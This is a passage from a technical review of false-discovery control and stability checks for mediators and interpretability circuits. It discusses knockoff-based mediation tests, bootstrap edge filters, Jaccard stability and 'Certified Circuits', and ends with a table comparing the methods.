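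The simplest way to combine the results is to multiply the two differences in importance. If either link is missing, its difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, and so is the product. This handles all three cases of the composite null. Unlike factor-adjusted mediation testing, it doesn't need an estimate of how common each case is.

The theorem requires splitting the data so that the two contests are independent. It also requires that the number of components grow and that the first-link statistics be weakly dependent. A pervasive factor violates the weak-dependence condition, because a chance correlation between the factor and the exposure gives every original that loads on the factor an advantage over its separately generated copy. If all pairs of components have a correlation of 0.8 and the chance correlation is two standard errors, originals with no first link win about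 90% of their first-link contests. Components that have only the second link could then enter the list many at once, as they can with FADMT.

Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations and 100 to 500 components, with a target FDR of 20%. In their linear designs, ten components have only the second link, a case the FADMT simulations don't include. They report that their method controlled the FDR in every setting, even without splitting the data and with correlations up to 0.9. These results are averages over 100 runs, so a single study could still produce many false discoveries.

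The method's main advantage appeared when the outcome depended on products or cosines of components. With random forests, it found 62% to 90% of the mediators in the main nonlinear simulations, while none of the five other methods found more than 17%. These designs have almost no linear effects, which left little for linear methods to detect. Correlation still reduced power in the cosine design, where the method found 83% to 90% of the mediators when the components were uncorrelated and 62% to 73% when every pair had a correlation of 0.3.

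Wang and colleagues also looked for brain measures that mediate the difference between men and women in the progression of dementia. They used 555 measures from MRI scans of 1,097 patients with mild cognitive impairment, with three cognitive scores as outcomes. Their method selected the volumes of the left hippocampus and left amygdala for every score, both with random forests and with the lasso.

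All six lists contain five measures, the fewest the threshold formula allows at a target of 20%, so the formula may have determined their length. Some entries look weak. In one random-forest list, the white matter volume of the left inferior temporal lobe has a p-value of 0.9 for its link to the outcome, and the interval for its mediation effect includes zero.

Head size is probably also a factor that the volumes share, and women have smaller heads on average. Wang and colleagues adjusted only for age, so the first link for the hippocampus or amygdala may partly reflect head size.

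### Components that survive resampling

Some interpretability researchers check whether the same components reappear when the data change, instead of testing them against a null hypothesis. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used the bootstrap, which draws new datasets of the same size from the original prompts with replacement. They scored the edges of a model with a refined form of attribution patching. Across ten samples, the scores of 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 changed sign on the name-completion task, as did those of 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

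Their filter computes each edge's average score over ten bootstrap runs and a 95% interval around it. An edge stays only if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on one side. On validation data, the filter alone helped circuits recover more of the model's task performance in all six combinations of model and task, but in four of the six it also made the circuits' overall behaviour less like the full model's.

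The interval is too narrow to serve as a significance test. The spread between bootstrap runs already estimates the standard error of an edge's average score, but the published formula also divides it by √10. With a threshold of zero, about 55% of edges with no average effect would pass. More bootstrap runs would push that share towards 100%.

In the 2026 version of their study, Méloux and colleagues measured how much whole circuits change, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Across three models and three tasks, the index averaged 0.56 between bootstrap samples, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. It averaged 0.79 between newly generated datasets and 0.80 between paraphrased ones. Changing the method could have a much larger effect. In one Llama model, one variant of the method produced a circuit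 that had an index of only 0.086 with the median circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index averages more than 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

They trace the instability to effects that vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean, and for attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. But even if the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 independent prompts give a z-score of 10. Such edges are easy to distinguish from zero, so much of the instability may come from edges near the cut-off for inclusion.

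Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn stability into a guarantee:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run any circuit-finding method on the rest. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Include a component if its probability of selection exceeds a threshold τ, with a margin for sampling error. Exclude it if its probability of being left out exceeds τ. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out of the circuit.
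3. With 99.9% confidence, each decision would stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log(p), rounded down.

For images, the default is p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. At this deletion rate, no threshold can guarantee stability under two changes. The paper reaches r = 59 in some settings. With τ = 0.95, this requires a deletion rate of about 99%, so each run would use only about one example in a hundred.

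On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the network's channels, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the channels. On a harder set of images, the certified circuits reached 94% and the full network 7%. But each circuit is specific to one class and is scored only on images of that class. A circuit that predicted "crocodile" for every image would score 100% on crocodiles, so part of the gain may come from a bias towards the circuit's own class.

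### Why a stable finding can still be spurious

Resampling reuses the same prompts, so it also reuses their chance errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 idle components and W at 2, about 62 have z-scores beyond 2.5. If an idle component has a z-score of exactly 2.5, its average effect keeps the same sign in more than 99% of bootstrap samples. It also keeps its sign in about 98% of random samples that leave out 60% of the prompts, which is above the 95% threshold in *Certified Circuits*. A search that selected components by the sign of their average effect would certify this idle component.

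New prompts remove this error because W takes a new value. On average, fewer than one of the 62 components would pass again. But new prompts do not remove errors that recur in every sample, such as the same-signed errors of attribution patching or the generic effects of the heads in Saha Roy's study. Anani and colleagues show that their method kept neurons that respond to hands and wrists out of the circuit for digital watches. If every photograph had shown a watch on a wrist, the method could have certified a wrist neuron too.

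The table compares these methods with those from earlier sections, including the comparison of selected components with matched random ones:

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | What a shared factor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Valid p-values that are independent or meet positive regression dependency | FDR at most q | Cause bursts of false reports |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | Valid p-values | FDR at most q under any dependence | Cause rarer bursts, at a high cost in power |
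| FarmTest | Few pervasive factors with mean zero, and few real effects | FDP near or below the target in large tables | Lead the method to subtract real effects that follow the factor |
| FADMT | Linear effects, few components with a second link, and factors unrelated to the exposure | FDP at most the target in the limit | Correlate the first-link tests, or hide mediators that act through the factor |
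| Knockoffs | Known distribution of the activations | FDR at most q | Leave few or no components on the list |
| Knockoffs for both links | Known distributions, split data and weakly dependent first-link statistics | FDR at most q as the number of components grows | Cause bursts through the first link |
| Bootstrap filter | Prompts that represent the behaviour | None for false discoveries | Make a chance error look stable |
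| Certified Circuits | A circuit-finding method that ignores the order of the examples | Same decisions after up to r changes to the dataset | Earn a certificate for a chance error |
| Matched random components | Random components comparable to the selected ones | A valid p-value for the selected set, if chosen on separate prompts | Distort the comparison if the loadings differ |
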